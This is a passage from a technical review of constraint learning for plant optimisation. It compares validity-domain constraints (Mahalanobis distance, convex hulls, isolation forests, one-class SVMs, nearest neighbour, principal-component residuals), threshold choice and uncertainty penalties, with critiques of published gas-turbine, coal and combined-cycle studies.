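Ellipsoids and single hulls work badly when the records follow a curve. If $x_1$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the plant always runs with $x_2=x_1^2$, the two variables have zero correlation, although $x_1$ determines $x_2$. The mean, (0, 1/3), has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, but the plant has never run there because $x_2$ is 0 whenever $x_1$ is 0. The real operating point (1, 1) has a distance of $\sqrt 8$, or 2.83, which exceeds the threshold of 2.45. The hull contains both points, so it fails to exclude (0, 1/3). Ashraf and colleagues list their reliance on the Mahalanobis constraint as a main limitation of the turbine study and call for constraints that capture nonlinear behaviour.

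A one-class support vector machine can follow such a curve. It places a bell-shaped bump on some of the records, which are its support vectors, and accepts a point if the weighted bumps add up to enough:

$$\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_j\exp\!\big(-\kappa\,\|x-x_j\|^2\big)\;\ge\;b.$$

Training determines the support vectors $V$, the weights $\alpha_j$ and the level $b$, while the engineer chooses $\kappa$, which controls the width of the bumps. Wide bumps merge and smooth over the curve. Narrow bumps can leave separate regions around individual records, and a local solver that starts in one region may never reach a better one. The exponential terms also make the constraint hard for a global solver.

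Each tree in an isolation forest splits the records at a random value of a random variable, then splits the parts again in the same way. Outliers end up alone after fewer cuts than ordinary records. For example, if a variable ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 in all records but one, where it is 0.95, the first random cut on that variable isolates the outlier with a probability of $0.35/0.55$, or 64%.

Shi and colleagues turn this into a constraint with a binary variable $y_{t\ell}$ for each final part, or leaf, $\ell$ of each tree $t$:

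$$\sum_{\ell}y_{t\ell}=1,\qquad y_{t\ell}=0\ \text{ if the leaf is at depth } d \text{ or less},\qquad l_{t\ell}\le x\le u_{t\ell}\ \text{ if } y_{t\ell}=1.$$

The point must therefore lie in a deep leaf of every tree. They set $d$ to 5 or 6, roughly half the average depth of the training records. Because each cut involves one variable, the permitted region consists of many small boxes, which approximate a slanted band with steps. The cuts are random, so changing the seed changes the region slightly. A leaf can include empty space next to a dense group of records, and an optimiser can choose a point there.

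The nearest-neighbour constraint is the easiest to explain to an operator, because the solver must stay close to conditions the plant has actually run in. If $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$th closest record, it requires

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|x-x_{(k)}\|_1\;\le\;\gamma,$$

where the distance adds up the absolute differences in the scaled variables. With $K=1$, the region is a set of diamonds around the records, so a faulty record brings its own diamond with it. Shi and colleagues use one neighbour and allow an average difference of a tenth of the range per variable. To keep the problem small, they include only the 10% of records with the best measured outcomes. This shortcut brings back some of the selection effect, since measurement noise means that a few of those records were merely lucky.

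The table gives the size of each constraint for a model with nine inputs and 577 records.

| Constraint | Shape of the region | Added to the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Box bounds | Box | 18 bounds |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ellipsoid | 1 convex quadratic inequality |
| Principal-component residual | Layer around a flat sheet | 1 convex quadratic inequality |
| Convex hull | Polytope | 577 continuous variables, 10 linear equations |
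| One-class support vector machine | Any smooth shape, possibly in pieces | 1 inequality with an exponential term per support vector |
| Isolation forest | Many small boxes | 1 binary variable per leaf of every tree |
| Nearest neighbour ($K=1$) | Diamonds around the records | 577 binary and about 11,000 continuous variables |

In a test with four variables, Shi and colleagues solved most problems within two seconds under every constraint except the support vector machine (they did not test box bounds separately). With that constraint and a linear regression as the learned model, all ten runs took nearly the full hour allowed, and the solver proved only two of the solutions optimal. Leaving out 90% of the records shortened the nearest-neighbour times.

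### Choosing the threshold

Apart from the basic hull, all the data-based constraints need a threshold or a similar setting. For the Mahalanobis distance, the usual choice comes from a theorem. If $n$ variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. The threshold that accepts a share $1-\alpha$ of such records is

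$$\tau=\sqrt{\chi^2_{n,\,1-\alpha}}.$$

| Number of variables | Accepts 95% | Accepts 99% | Accepts 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.58 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 3.03 | 3.72 |
| 6 | 3.55 | 4.10 | 4.74 |
| 9 | 4.11 | 4.65 | 5.28 |

The threshold rises with the number of variables because each one adds its own variation. An engineer who copies 2.45 from a two-variable example to a nine-variable problem would reject most of the plant's ordinary operation.

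Plant records, including the turbine's, are rarely normally distributed. Among several hundred normally distributed records, the extremes should lie about 3 standard deviations from the mean. The turbine's fuel flow stays within 1.9 standard deviations of its mean, while the highest outlet temperature of the performance heater, 425 °F, is 5.7 above its mean. With the nine-variable threshold of 4.11, the ellipsoid alone would allow a fuel flow of 62 lb/s, against a recorded maximum of 50, provided that the other inputs moved with it. It would also exclude the recorded temperature of 425 °F. Adding box bounds would keep the fuel flow within its recorded range, but the ellipsoid would still exclude that temperature.

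Shi and colleagues use the chi-square rule with 95% acceptance in their experiments, on data they generated from a normal distribution. For other data, they advise tuning the threshold. One way is to calculate the distances of records that were not used to compute $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, and set the threshold at a high percentile of those distances. With 115 held-out records, if the threshold is the 111th smallest distance, a new record of the same kind has at least a 95% probability of meeting it, whatever the distribution. The method also works for nearest-neighbour distances, support vector scores and principal-component residuals.

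The held-out records must come from separate periods of operation. Two 15-minute averages from the same afternoon are nearly identical, so a random split makes the held-out distances too small. Holding out whole days or weeks gives a more realistic threshold.

In the coal study, Ashraf and colleagues instead left the choice of tolerance to the plant's experts and compared six values from 0.05 to 0.30. They ran the optimiser from 219 starting points and checked whether scaled steam pressure and scaled air flow still had similar distributions in the solutions, using the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which is small when two distributions match. The statistic was 0.13 in the records and 30.2 in the solutions without the constraint. It stayed below 1 with tolerances up to 0.15 and reached 6.6 with looser ones. These results show which tolerances keep the solutions similar to past operation. However,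 the constraint itself enforces this similarity, so the results cannot be used to judge whether a looser limit would have been better for the plant.

None of these rules takes account of the model's accuracy, which can be poor even close to the data. The engineer can account for this by plotting held-out prediction errors against distance and setting the threshold at the largest distance where the errors are acceptable. Few records will lie near the threshold, which is a problem because the optimiser will often stop there. The engineer should therefore choose a threshold where the error would be acceptable for the recommendation itself, not just for an average point inside it.

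### The turbine study's tolerance of 0.9

For the 390 MW solution, Ashraf and colleagues set the tolerance on the Mahalanobis distance to 0.9. This figure cannot be in the units of their formula. A Mahalanobis distance is never smaller than the standardised deviation of any single variable. Writing $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of variable $i$ and $e_i$ for the vector that picks it out, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

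$$(x_i-\mu_i)^2=\big(e_i^{\top}\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)\big)^2\;\le\;\sigma_i^2\,d(x)^2.$$

The recommended fuel flow is 47.4 lb/s. Fuel flow in the records has a mean of 39 lb/s and a standard deviation of 5.65 lb/s, so the recommended value alone is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the distance of the whole point must be at least 1.5. If that distance had actually been limited to 0.9, the fuel flow would have stayed between 33.9 and 44.1 lb/s. Reading 0.9 as $\tau^2$ instead of $\tau$ raises the upper limit only to 44.4 lb/s.

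The limit would also exclude nearly all of the plant's history. In any set of records, the average squared distance from the mean equals the number of variables (or very slightly less, depending on the covariance formula). With nine inputs, a typical record is therefore about 3 from the mean. If the inputs were normally distributed, only about one record in 4,000 would be within 0.9 of the mean.

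The extrapolation runs are also hard to explain. Their tolerances were 0.4, 0.45 and 0.6, yet the recommended fuel flows were higher than any in the training data. A limit of 0.6 would allow this only if the highest fuel flow in training were within 0.6 standard deviations of the mean. In the full records, the highest fuel flow is 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

A difference in scaling could explain the figures. The study scales its variables from 0 to 1. If it calculated the distance from deviations on that scale but used a covariance matrix from standardised records, the fuel flow would contribute $(47.4-39)/21=0.4$ instead of 1.5. A tolerance of 0.9 would then correspond to a true distance of roughly 3, a sensible value. Dividing the squared distance by the number of variables would have a similar effect, making a limit of 0.9 equivalent to a true distance of 2.7. Both explanations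 are guesses, but Ashraf and colleagues have published their code, and anyone who wants to reuse the tolerance should first check there how the distance is computed.

The puzzle doesn't undermine the comparison between the two 390 MW solutions, because the constraint clearly moved the recommendation back to a plausible fuel flow. But it does mean that the value of $\tau$ cannot be used for another plant. *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential*, a related combined-cycle study, varied $\tau$ until the predicted performance of the individual turbines matched what the plant-level solution required, but it reports no values of $\tau$ to use instead.

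### Fix the weather before measuring distance

Unusual weather should not reduce the distance allowed for the settings, because nobody can choose the weather. The highest recorded temperature, 34 °C, is 2.2 standard deviations above the turbine's average of 26 °C. If the distance includes the weather and the threshold is 2, no settings are permissible at 34 °C. With the nine-variable threshold of 4.11, the settings are allowed a distance of 4.11 in average weather but at most 3.49 at 34 °C.

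Ignoring the weather is no better. A compressor pressure that is normal on a cool day could then pass on a hot day, when the machine may be unable to reach it at the same fuel flow. Maragno and colleagues treat the domain as a set $\mathcal X(w)$ that depends on the fixed conditions $w$. For the ellipsoid, the exact form follows from splitting the distance. Let $v$ contain the settings and the variables that respond to them. Then

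$$d(v,w)^2=d(w)^2+(v-m_w)^{\top}C^{-1}(v-m_w),$$

$$m_w=\mu_v+\Sigma_{vw}\Sigma_{ww}^{-1}(w-\mu_w),\qquad C=\Sigma_{vv}-\Sigma_{vw}\Sigma_{ww}^{-1}\Sigma_{wv}.$$

The subscripts on $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ mark the parts that belong to $v$ and $w$. The first term measures how unusual the weather is, and the second how unusual the settings are for that weather. The engineer limits only the second term. With six variables in $v$, the 95% chi-square threshold is 3.55 in any weather.

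The first term is still useful as a warning, because a very large value means the model has little evidence for such a day, whatever the settings. A hull makes this check automatically, since its weights must also reproduce today's weather. If today is hotter than every day in the data, no weights can do so, and the solver reports that the problem has no solution.

Adding the required power to $w$ fixes it in the same way. The solver then compares a recommendation for 390 MW with operation near 390 MW, not with the average of all loads.

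### Do the correlations encode physics?

Ashraf and colleagues justify the turbine's constraint by arguing that physical laws govern how the process varies, so the joint distribution of the records captures those laws. This argument is convincing for some variables. Burning more fuel at high load requires more air, and the compressor's discharge pressure rises with it. The constraint rejected a solution that combined the lowest recorded fuel flow with nearly full power, which no machine of this kind could deliver. In the tank example, the covariance matrix captured a mass balance that no one had specified.

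But controllers and people also produce correlations. In the coal study, Ashraf and colleagues attribute the large number of correlated variables to how the control layer synchronises the plant. Three variables (the main steam temperature, the reheat temperature and the condenser vacuum) vary independently of the rest, and the plant maintains them according to the process dynamics and the operators' experience. Different control settings or operators could produce different correlations in data from the same equipment.

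The combined-cycle plant shows how much such patterns can vary. Its two 395 MW gas turbines run in the same weather. The performance heater's outlet temperature averages 411 °F on both, but its standard deviation is 2.5 °F on the first and 1.5 °F on the second. A temperature of 404 °F is therefore 2.8 standard deviations below average on the first and 4.7 on the second. A threshold of 4.11 could accept it on the first but would always reject it on the second, although the second turbine has run at 404 °F. The physics of heating gas is presumably the same on both, so the difference probably reflects how tightly each turbine holds the temperature.

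The amount of data matters too. The combined-cycle study used 577 15-minute records, or about six days of operation. Six days may cover a wide range of loads, but they can hardly show what happens under a different control policy or in winter (the lowest recorded temperature is 20 °C). The turbine study probably used the same records, because its machine has almost the same averages and standard deviations as the first gas turbine in the combined-cycle study.

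A constraint built from past operating data can exclude good settings. Suppose that operators have always raised the air flow together with the fuel, giving a correlation of 0.95, although the machine would run better with less air. At average fuel flow and with a threshold of 2.45, the ellipse lets the air flow move only 0.76 standard deviations from its mean, compared with 2.45 if the two were uncorrelated. The solver will return the best setting inside the ellipse, and its result will not show that a better one exists outside.

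Trials inside the domain cannot reveal this loss either. Ashraf and colleagues tested their recommendations on the coal-fired plant by holding its operation close to the recommended values and averaging the measurements over ten minutes. Efficiency rose by 0.64 percentage points on average, and heat rate fell by 93 kJ/kWh. The trials show that the plant could follow the recommendations, but they are weaker evidence of the size of the gain. In the best case, the model predicted an efficiency of 40.82% and the measured value was 42.43%, an error more than twice the average gain. Every recommendation also respected the historical correlations, so the trials did not test what the plant could have gained by breaking one.

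To judge whether a correlation in the data comes from physics or from operating habit, an engineer can read the control logic and look for periods when a loop was in manual mode or had a different set point. A correlation that persists through such changes, or appears in a sister machine with other operators, is more likely to be physical. If the correlation disappears, the plant can probably run outside the usual pattern.

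Loosening the constraint in that direction is still risky, because the model may be inaccurate there even though the plant can run there. The network was trained on the same records of habitual operation, which contain little evidence about the effect of air flow separate from fuel flow. The engineer needs new measurements from outside the usual operating pattern before using the model to optimise there.

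## Choosing a region constraint from the test results

The shape of a validity domain determines which points the solver can choose, but not whether the point it returns is good. To judge that, the engineer needs to know the true performance at that point. Test functions and simulators can provide this anywhere, but plant records only cover conditions where the plant has run.

### Seven functions with a known minimum

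Shi and colleagues compared six kinds of constraint on seven standard test functions with 2 to 10 variables. For each function, they drew ten data sets of 1,000 points from normal distributions with random correlations and added noise to the outcomes. They fitted three models to each data set: a linear regression, a neural network and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They solved the resulting 210 optimisation problems with each constraint and with none of the six. The solver always had to keep each variable within its range in the data, so the baseline amounts to box bounds.

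Their main score is the share of the avoidable loss that a constraint removes. If $x_{\text{box}}$ is the recommendation with box bounds only, $x_{\text{con}}$ the one with the constraint and $x^*$ the true minimum, the share is

$$\frac{f(x_{\text{box}})-f(x_{\text{con}})}{f(x_{\text{box}})-f(x^*)}.$$

A constraint that leads to the true minimum scores 100%, and one that makes no difference scores 0.

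| Constraint | Share of the loss removed | Reduction in optimality error | Problems with a better result than box bounds | Problems with a worse result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% | 194 | 15 |
| One-class support vector machine | 62.1% | 75.2% | 172 | 38 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.2% | 62.5% | 173 | 30 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% | 159 | 36 |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% | 146 | 36 |
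| Principal-component residual | 21.3% | 23.3% | 95 | 74 |

Problems not counted as a win or a loss were ties. Five of the six constraints beat box bounds at least four times as often as they lost to them, which is good evidence for using some constraint on how variables combine. The sixth, the principal-component residual, did much worse. Shi and colleagues kept all but one principal component, so the solver could still move along a hyperplane through the data to the edge of the box.

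The support vector machine might have scored higher with more computing time. On the two functions with the most variables, the solver found no feasible point within an hour in 9 of the 40 runs that used random forests or neural networks. A faster approximate method removed 64.3% of the loss, slightly more than the exact method did.

The models in this test were much less accurate than the turbine models. On held-out data, the random forests had $R^2$ values between 0.15 and 0.45, most of the neural networks were in a similar range, and the linear regressions were close to zero. But the noise had the same variance as the function values, so even a perfect model would have scored only about 0.5, and some of the random forests were close to that. Because a region constraint has more to correct when the model's errors are this large, an engineer with an accurate model should expect a smaller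 benefit.

### Could the engineer have copied the best record?

An engineer can also do without a model and return to the settings with the best recorded outcome. Shi and colleagues report the true value at those settings, averaged over the ten data sets for each function. The table gives the number of functions on which the neural network's recommendation was better on average than those settings. For the second column, they repeated the experiment after removing the data around the minimum.

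| Constraint used with the neural network | Beat the best record, original data | Beat the best record, centre removed |
|---|---|---|
| Box bounds only | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Isolation forest | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| One-class support vector machine | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Convex hull | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Principal-component residual | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

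With most of the constraints, optimising over the network was usually worse than copying the best record, although it was much better than optimising with box bounds alone. The contrast is clearest with the linear regressions. On the Powell function, which has a minimum of zero, the isolation forest lowered their average result from 30,014 to 197, but the best record had a true value of 110. The constraint removed nearly all the loss by keeping the solver near the data, and the regression contributed nothing useful.

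The choice of model had as large an effect as the choice of constraint. With box bounds only, the random forest's recommendations on four of the functions had true values 9 to 26 times lower than the neural network's. On four of the seven functions, they were also better than the neural network's with a Mahalanobis constraint. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a value below the lowest one in that data. Its predictions also stay constant far from the data, so a solver gains nothing by going further out.

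Random forest predictions change in steps, which is a drawback for plant optimisation. A local solver such as IPOPT has no slope to follow, and a mixed-integer solver needs binary variables to represent the trees. On the ten-variable function, the random forest problems took longer to solve than the others, whichever constraint Shi and colleagues used.

### The data surrounded the answer

Shi and colleagues centred every data set on the function's true minimum. The mean of the data was therefore almost exactly the best answer, and a rule that ignored the model and returned the mean would have removed nearly 100% of the loss. Lowering the Mahalanobis constraint's threshold towards zero could have achieved the same result. The score of 46.2% reflects the chosen threshold, which accepts 95% of the data, as much as the shape of the ellipsoid.

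As a made-up example, suppose the recorded values of a setting $x$ are centred on 0, and a faulty model always leads the optimiser to the upper edge of the permitted region. The loss is the squared distance from the true optimum.

| Upper edge of the region | Loss if the optimum is at 0 | Loss if the optimum is at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 |

Tightening the region always helps if the optimum is at the centre of the data, but does harm if the optimum lies to one side. Plant records are centred on the settings operators usually choose, and an engineer who optimises the plant presumably hopes to find better settings elsewhere.

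The isolation forest's lead is probably due partly to its tight region. An ordinary isolation forest scores a point by its average depth over all the trees, but this constraint rejects any point that lands in a shallow leaf of even one tree. With the software's default of 100 trees, a typical record that had an independent 2% chance of landing in a shallow leaf of each tree would pass all 100 only 13% of the time. The Mahalanobis constraint accepted 95% of the data, so the two regions may have differed greatly in size as well as shape. The nearest-neighbour constraint had a different advantage, because it used only the 10% of records with the best outcomes.

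The repeat experiment does not settle the matter. Shi and colleagues drew 1,500 points for each data set and deleted those within a certain radius of the minimum, but the remaining points still surrounded it, so their mean was still close to the best answer. The deletion also removed few points in the larger problems, because few points lie near the centre when there are many variables. For eight uncorrelated variables with equal variance, the radius they used would delete about 2% of the points, compared with 22% for two.

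The isolation forest again gave the best average result in 14 of the 21 combinations of function and model. However, it did worse than box bounds alone for random forests on the two-variable Peaks function, averaging −1.92 compared with −2.39, where lower is better.

An engineer who has a simulator, or can invent a function that resembles the plant, can run a fairer comparison:

1. Place the true optimum near the edge of the data or slightly outside it.
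2. Set every threshold so that each constraint accepts the same share of held-out records.
3. Compare the true outcomes with each other and with the best record.

The second step separates the effect of a region's shape from the effect of its size.

### Tests of the extended hull

Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, tested the convex hull that includes outputs as well as inputs. They also used problems with a known truth and measured four kinds of error:

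- the gap between the predicted optimal value and the true one
- the distance between the recommended settings and the best settings
- the model's error at the recommended point
- the amount by which the recommendation violates a true constraint

They report that the extended hull routinely outperformed existing validity domains, most clearly on the third measure, the optimality error. It also reduced constraint violations in two stylised optimisation problems. It took little more time than the ordinary hull and less time than the isolation forest.

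Part of this advantage is built in, because the extended hull rules out any prediction better than the best record. But a small optimality error means only that the forecast is accurate, and the recommended settings may still be mediocre. In Shi and colleagues' tests of random forests on the Griewank function, whose minimum is zero, the Mahalanobis constraint had the smallest optimality error (0.04, compared with 0.17 for the isolation forest), but its recommendations had a worse true value (0.27, compared with 0.09).

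Zhu and Burer also prove that the lowest objective value in the extended hull approaches the true minimum as noise-free feasible records fill the space of possible operation. A linear function over a hull is lowest at one of the hull's corners, and each corner here is a record, so the theorem means that the best record approaches the best setting if the plant has tried nearly everything. Plants with six or more free variables never come close to that, so for them the evidence for the extended hull comes from the test results.

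Neither hull suits problems with very many variables. Zhu and Burer cite an argument that a new data point almost never falls inside the hull of the existing points when there are 100 or more variables.

### A simulated air-separation plant

Chemical plants can have far more variables. GAMS's *Embedding machine learning directly into optimization* (2026) describes a study by McKenzie, Swartz and Corbett of an air-separation unit, which cools air until it liquefies and separates it into products such as nitrogen. The unit's electricity cost changes during the day, so the optimiser must decide when to store liquid nitrogen and when to evaporate it. GAMS sells the modelling software that the researchers used.

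The detailed simulator has more than 3,800 state variables, such as temperatures and compositions at different points in the equipment. Principal component analysis reduced them to ten, which captured over 99.9% of the variance. A ReLU network then learned how these ten change over 15 minutes in response to four inputs the operator can adjust. The optimiser applied the network 20 times in sequence to predict five hours ahead.

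The validity domain was a limit on the principal-component residual, the constraint that came last in the tests with known functions. It is much stronger here because it restricts far more directions. Shi and colleagues restricted only one, while a residual based on ten components out of 3,800 variables restricts every direction outside those ten. A point that breaks the usual relations between temperatures, pressures and compositions will almost certainly have a large residual.

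| | Solve time | Objective value |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulator | 3,337 s | 222.03 |
| Learned model | 4.05 s | 221.85 |
| Learned model, second stage | 1.45 s | 221.94 |

GAMS labels the learned model's two objective values as actual, which presumably means that the researchers ran the recommended inputs through the detailed simulator. If so, the first recommendation loses only 0.08%, and it takes about one eight-hundredth of the time. The second stage dealt with several different input sequences giving nearly the same result. Both methods recommended storing liquid nitrogen while electricity was cheap and evaporating it at peak prices.

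These results support the method as a whole but don't show how much the constraint contributed, because GAMS reports no run without it. The constraint was also a useful warning. Late in the five hours, it showed that the learned model was near the limit of its data, close to the point where the compressor would surge (the flow through it would briefly reverse), so the researchers could see where they needed more simulations.

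The network also predicts the residual, so the constraint is itself learned. The solver could satisfy it by finding inputs for which the network underestimates the residual. An engineer can check for this by running the detailed simulation at the recommended inputs and calculating the residual from the results. If it is much larger than predicted, the optimiser has exploited errors in the validity domain as well as in the model.

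### Four studies of power plants

Results from simulators and test functions don't show whether a real plant improves. Four studies used power-plant data to test a Mahalanobis constraint or a similar limit on pairs of variables. They differ most in what they compared the recommendations with.

| Plant | Evidence for the recommendations | Did operators apply them? |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, 660 MW | Measurements averaged over ten minutes | Yes |
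| Combined cycle, 1,180 MW | Comparison with the plant's data | No trial described |
| Gas turbine, 395 MW | Comparison with held-out records at 385–395 MW | No trial described |
| Gas turbine and coal plant, two-level problem | Model predictions and density of past operation | No trial described |

Only the coal study by Ashraf and colleagues therefore shows that a plant could hold the recommended conditions.

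#### The combined-cycle plant

*Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO2 Reduction Potential* reports an average efficiency gain of 0.76 percentage points from optimising the plant from the top down. The researchers first trained a plant-level network on the power, efficiency and heat rate of the individual machines, and searched it for the best combination of these inputs. They then looked for settings at which each machine would deliver its part of that combination. Without the Mahalanobis constraint, the solver returned plant efficiencies and heat rates outside their normal ranges.

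The study calls the gain verified and reports that the predicted efficiencies matched the plant's actual data to within 0.1% at 950 MW (about 0.06 percentage points) and 0.04% at 1,090 MW (about 0.02 percentage points). If these data are records of the plant running in nearly the recommended conditions, the plant has already reached the higher efficiency, and operators could improve the average by choosing those conditions more often. That would be useful to know, but it is weaker evidence than a trial, because a record can show high efficiency as a result of a meter error or a brief fluctuation, and the recommended settings would not reproduce either.

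The plant-level efficiency network has a test RMSE of 0.29 points, so the gain is 2.6 times the model's typical error. That ratio is less reassuring than it would be for a single prediction, because the optimiser chose this one from many. If all the permissible conditions were equally efficient and the errors were independent and normal, the best of 100 candidates would still appear 0.73 points better than average.

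This calculation is an illustration and does not refute the result. Neighbouring predictions share their errors, and the ellipsoid limits how many separate neighbourhoods the solver can reach, so the real search probably had fewer than 100 independent chances. The close match with plant data also suggests that some of the gain is real, but a trial would be needed to show how much. The study estimates a saving of 26 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by applying the gain to the world's gas power plants, so any overestimate in the 0.76 points also inflates that figure.

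#### The turbine above 380 MW

The gas turbine's runs at 385, 390 and 395 MW are a harder test than a random split, because the networks' training data included no operation above 380 MW. Ashraf and colleagues let the inputs rise to 1.8 on a scale where the recorded data range from 0 to 1.

With the Mahalanobis constraint, the predicted efficiencies were 42.8–42.9% and the predicted heat rates about 8,510 kJ/kWh, both within the turbine's recorded range. The two predictions also roughly agree. This heat rate implies an efficiency of 42.3%, and the difference of 0.5–0.6 points is close to the efficiency network's test RMSE of 0.46 points.

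Ashraf and colleagues compared the recommended inputs with the held-out values, but did not report how well the networks predicted efficiency and heat rate at the held-out records. Reporting this would have provided a stronger test, because it would have measured the extrapolation error directly. The comparison they made shows that the solver chose plausible inputs, but not whether the predicted efficiency at those inputs was right.

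The test also covers only extrapolation along the line that the turbine's variables already follow at lower power. Success at 395 MW is therefore no evidence about changes that break the usual relation between those variables, such as less air at the same fuel flow.

#### A two-level problem with many thresholds

In *Data-driven Bi-level Optimization of Thermal Power Systems with embedded Artificial Neural Networks*, Ansar, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested a series of Mahalanobis thresholds, each set at a different percentile of the distances in the plant's records. The lower level of their problem minimises predicted heat rate inside the ellipsoid, and the upper level maximises predicted power among the lower level's solutions. To solve both levels at once, they replaced the lower one with equations that every local minimum must satisfy.

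| | Gas turbine, 395 MW | Coal plant, 660 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Percentiles tried | 75–95 | 81–95 |
| Runs with a feasible solution | 10 of 21 | 12 of 15 |
| Predicted heat rate in those runs (kJ/kWh) | 8,159–8,265 | 7,337–7,423 |
| Predicted power in those runs (MW) | 381–402 | 398–583 |
| Test RMSE of the heat-rate model (kJ/kWh) | 228 | 90 |

Feasible and infeasible runs alternated as the threshold rose. For the turbine, for example, the solver succeeded at the 75th percentile, failed at the 76th and succeeded again at the 77th. But each larger ellipsoid contains the smaller ones, and the predicted heat rate has a minimum in each, so the failures probably come from the solver and the rewritten equations, not from the regions. An engineer who gets an infeasible result should try other starting points before concluding that the validity domain is too tight.

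The predicted heat rates fell steadily as the ellipsoid grew, as expected when the solver has more room. But the total improvement was smaller than the model's typical error (RMSE) in both cases, at 106 kJ/kWh against 228 for the turbine and 86 against 90 for the coal plant. Predicted power at the coal plant changed abruptly, from 554 MW at the 82nd percentile to 423 at the 84th and 398 at the 86th, which suggests that the solver stopped at different local solutions.

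Ansar and colleagues set the threshold at the 89th percentile for the turbine and the 94th for the coal plant because those runs gave the best combination of predicted power and heat rate. Choosing a threshold this way selects again among the model's errors. An engineer can avoid this by setting the threshold from held-out records before running the optimisation.

The turbine results also show that constraining the inputs to an ellipsoid does not keep the predicted output within the recorded range. All ten feasible solutions lie within the ellipsoid, but their predicted heat rates are below the lowest in the machine's records, 8,377 kJ/kWh. The chosen solution, at 8,159, implies an efficiency of 44.1%, about one percentage point above the highest on record. The study's abstract gives a heat rate of 7,542, which would imply 47.7%, but its results list 8,159. That is 218 kJ/kWh below the lowest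 recorded heat rate, a difference slightly smaller than the model's RMSE, so a model error of ordinary size could account for all of it. The extended hull would have excluded all ten solutions.

### Matching the constraint to the problem

No test has compared all these constraints on real plant data where the optimum lies away from the centre, so the ranking from the test functions is only a starting point. The shape of the records, the number of variables and the solver narrow the choice more reliably.

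When constraints can follow the same shape, the choice between them often depends on the solver. An isolation forest needs binary variables, so it suits a mixed-integer solver that already handles a ReLU network. A one-class support vector machine is smooth, so a local solver can use it with a SiLU or tanh network. The hour-long runs in the tests came from a global solver trying to prove optimality, which a local solver does not prove.

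The table's limits on the number of variables are rough judgements. The comparison on test functions stopped at ten variables, and a hull built from a few hundred records already rejects much ordinary operation at nine. The engineer should keep the box bounds alongside any other constraint except the hulls.

| Shape of the records | Number of variables | Solver | Constraint to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
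| Fill most of the box | 1–3 | Any | Box bounds |
| One straight, elongated cloud | Up to a few dozen, with many more records than variables | Local nonlinear, or mixed-integer with quadratic constraints | Mahalanobis distance |
| One cloud with irregular edges and no large gaps | Up to about 5 | Linear, mixed-integer or local nonlinear | Convex hull |
| The same, where a prediction better than every record would be implausible | Up to about 5 | Mixed-integer or local nonlinear | Extended convex hull |
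| Curved, or in several clusters | Up to about 10 | Mixed-integer | Isolation forest |
| Curved, without separate clusters | Up to about 10 | Local nonlinear, from several starting points | One-class support vector machine |
| A few hundred scattered records, where operators want a precedent for each recommendation | Up to about 10 | Mixed-integer | Nearest neighbour |
| Close to a flat sheet with far fewer dimensions than variables | Hundreds or thousands | Local nonlinear | Principal-component residual, with limits on the retained components |

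## Penalties and margins for uncertain predictions

A validity domain treats every point inside it alike, although the learned model may predict some of them much less reliably than others. An engineer can allow for this by estimating how uncertain each prediction is and making doubtful settings less attractive. With $u(x)$ as the estimate of uncertainty, the problem becomes

$$\min_x\;\hat f(x)+\lambda\,u(x).$$

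The added term is a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Three choices of $u$ are common.

| Choice of $u(x)$ | Where it comes from | Where it can be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the data | A formula applied to the records | Close to records that the model fits badly |
| Ensemble disagreement | The spread of predictions from several separately trained networks | Where all the networks extrapolate in the same way |
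| Gaussian-process variance | A model that predicts from nearby records and gives each prediction a variance | Where the output changes faster than the model assumes |

### How large should the penalty be?

In this made-up example, an optimiser can choose between the turbine's present settings, a real improvement and a false one. The uncertainty $u$ is an estimate of the typical error, in kJ/kWh. The last three columns give the penalised heat rate, with the optimiser's choice in bold.

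| | True heat rate | Predicted | $u$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=3$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present settings | 8,500 | 8,500 | 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 | **8,500** |
| Real improvement | 8,440 | 8,430 | 20 | 8,450 | **8,490** | 8,530 |
| False improvement | 8,800 | 8,200 | 100 | **8,300** | 8,500 | 8,700 |

With $\lambda=1$ the penalty is too small to cancel the false gain, and with $\lambda=5$ it is large enough to cancel the real one. The optimiser reaches the real gain only when $\lambda$ is between about 2.9 and 3.5, and the engineer cannot find that range without knowing the true heat rates.

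If the estimate of $u$ for the false improvement were 60 instead of 100, no value of $\lambda$ would work. The optimiser would choose the false improvement for any $\lambda$ below 5 and the present settings for any $\lambda$ above 5.

With a hard limit such as $u(x)\le 50$, the optimiser finds the real improvement in both cases. The limit excludes every point above it, however large the predicted gain. A large enough predicted gain can outweigh any penalty, and false gains are often the largest. If $\hat f$ and $u$ were convex, then for each limit some value of $\lambda$ would give the same result. Neural networks are rarely convex, so an optimiser with a limit can reach points that it could not reach with any penalty.

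But a hard limit rejects any point just beyond the threshold, no matter how good it looks, and may leave the solver with no feasible point. A limit of 15 would have blocked the real improvement here. A limit and a penalty can also be used together, with the limit excluding the most doubtful points and the penalty applying to the rest.

### Training a pessimistic model

Conservative objective models, the method of Trabucco and colleagues, build the penalty into the network's weights. The method assumes that higher outputs are better, as with efficiency, and trains the network in a loop:

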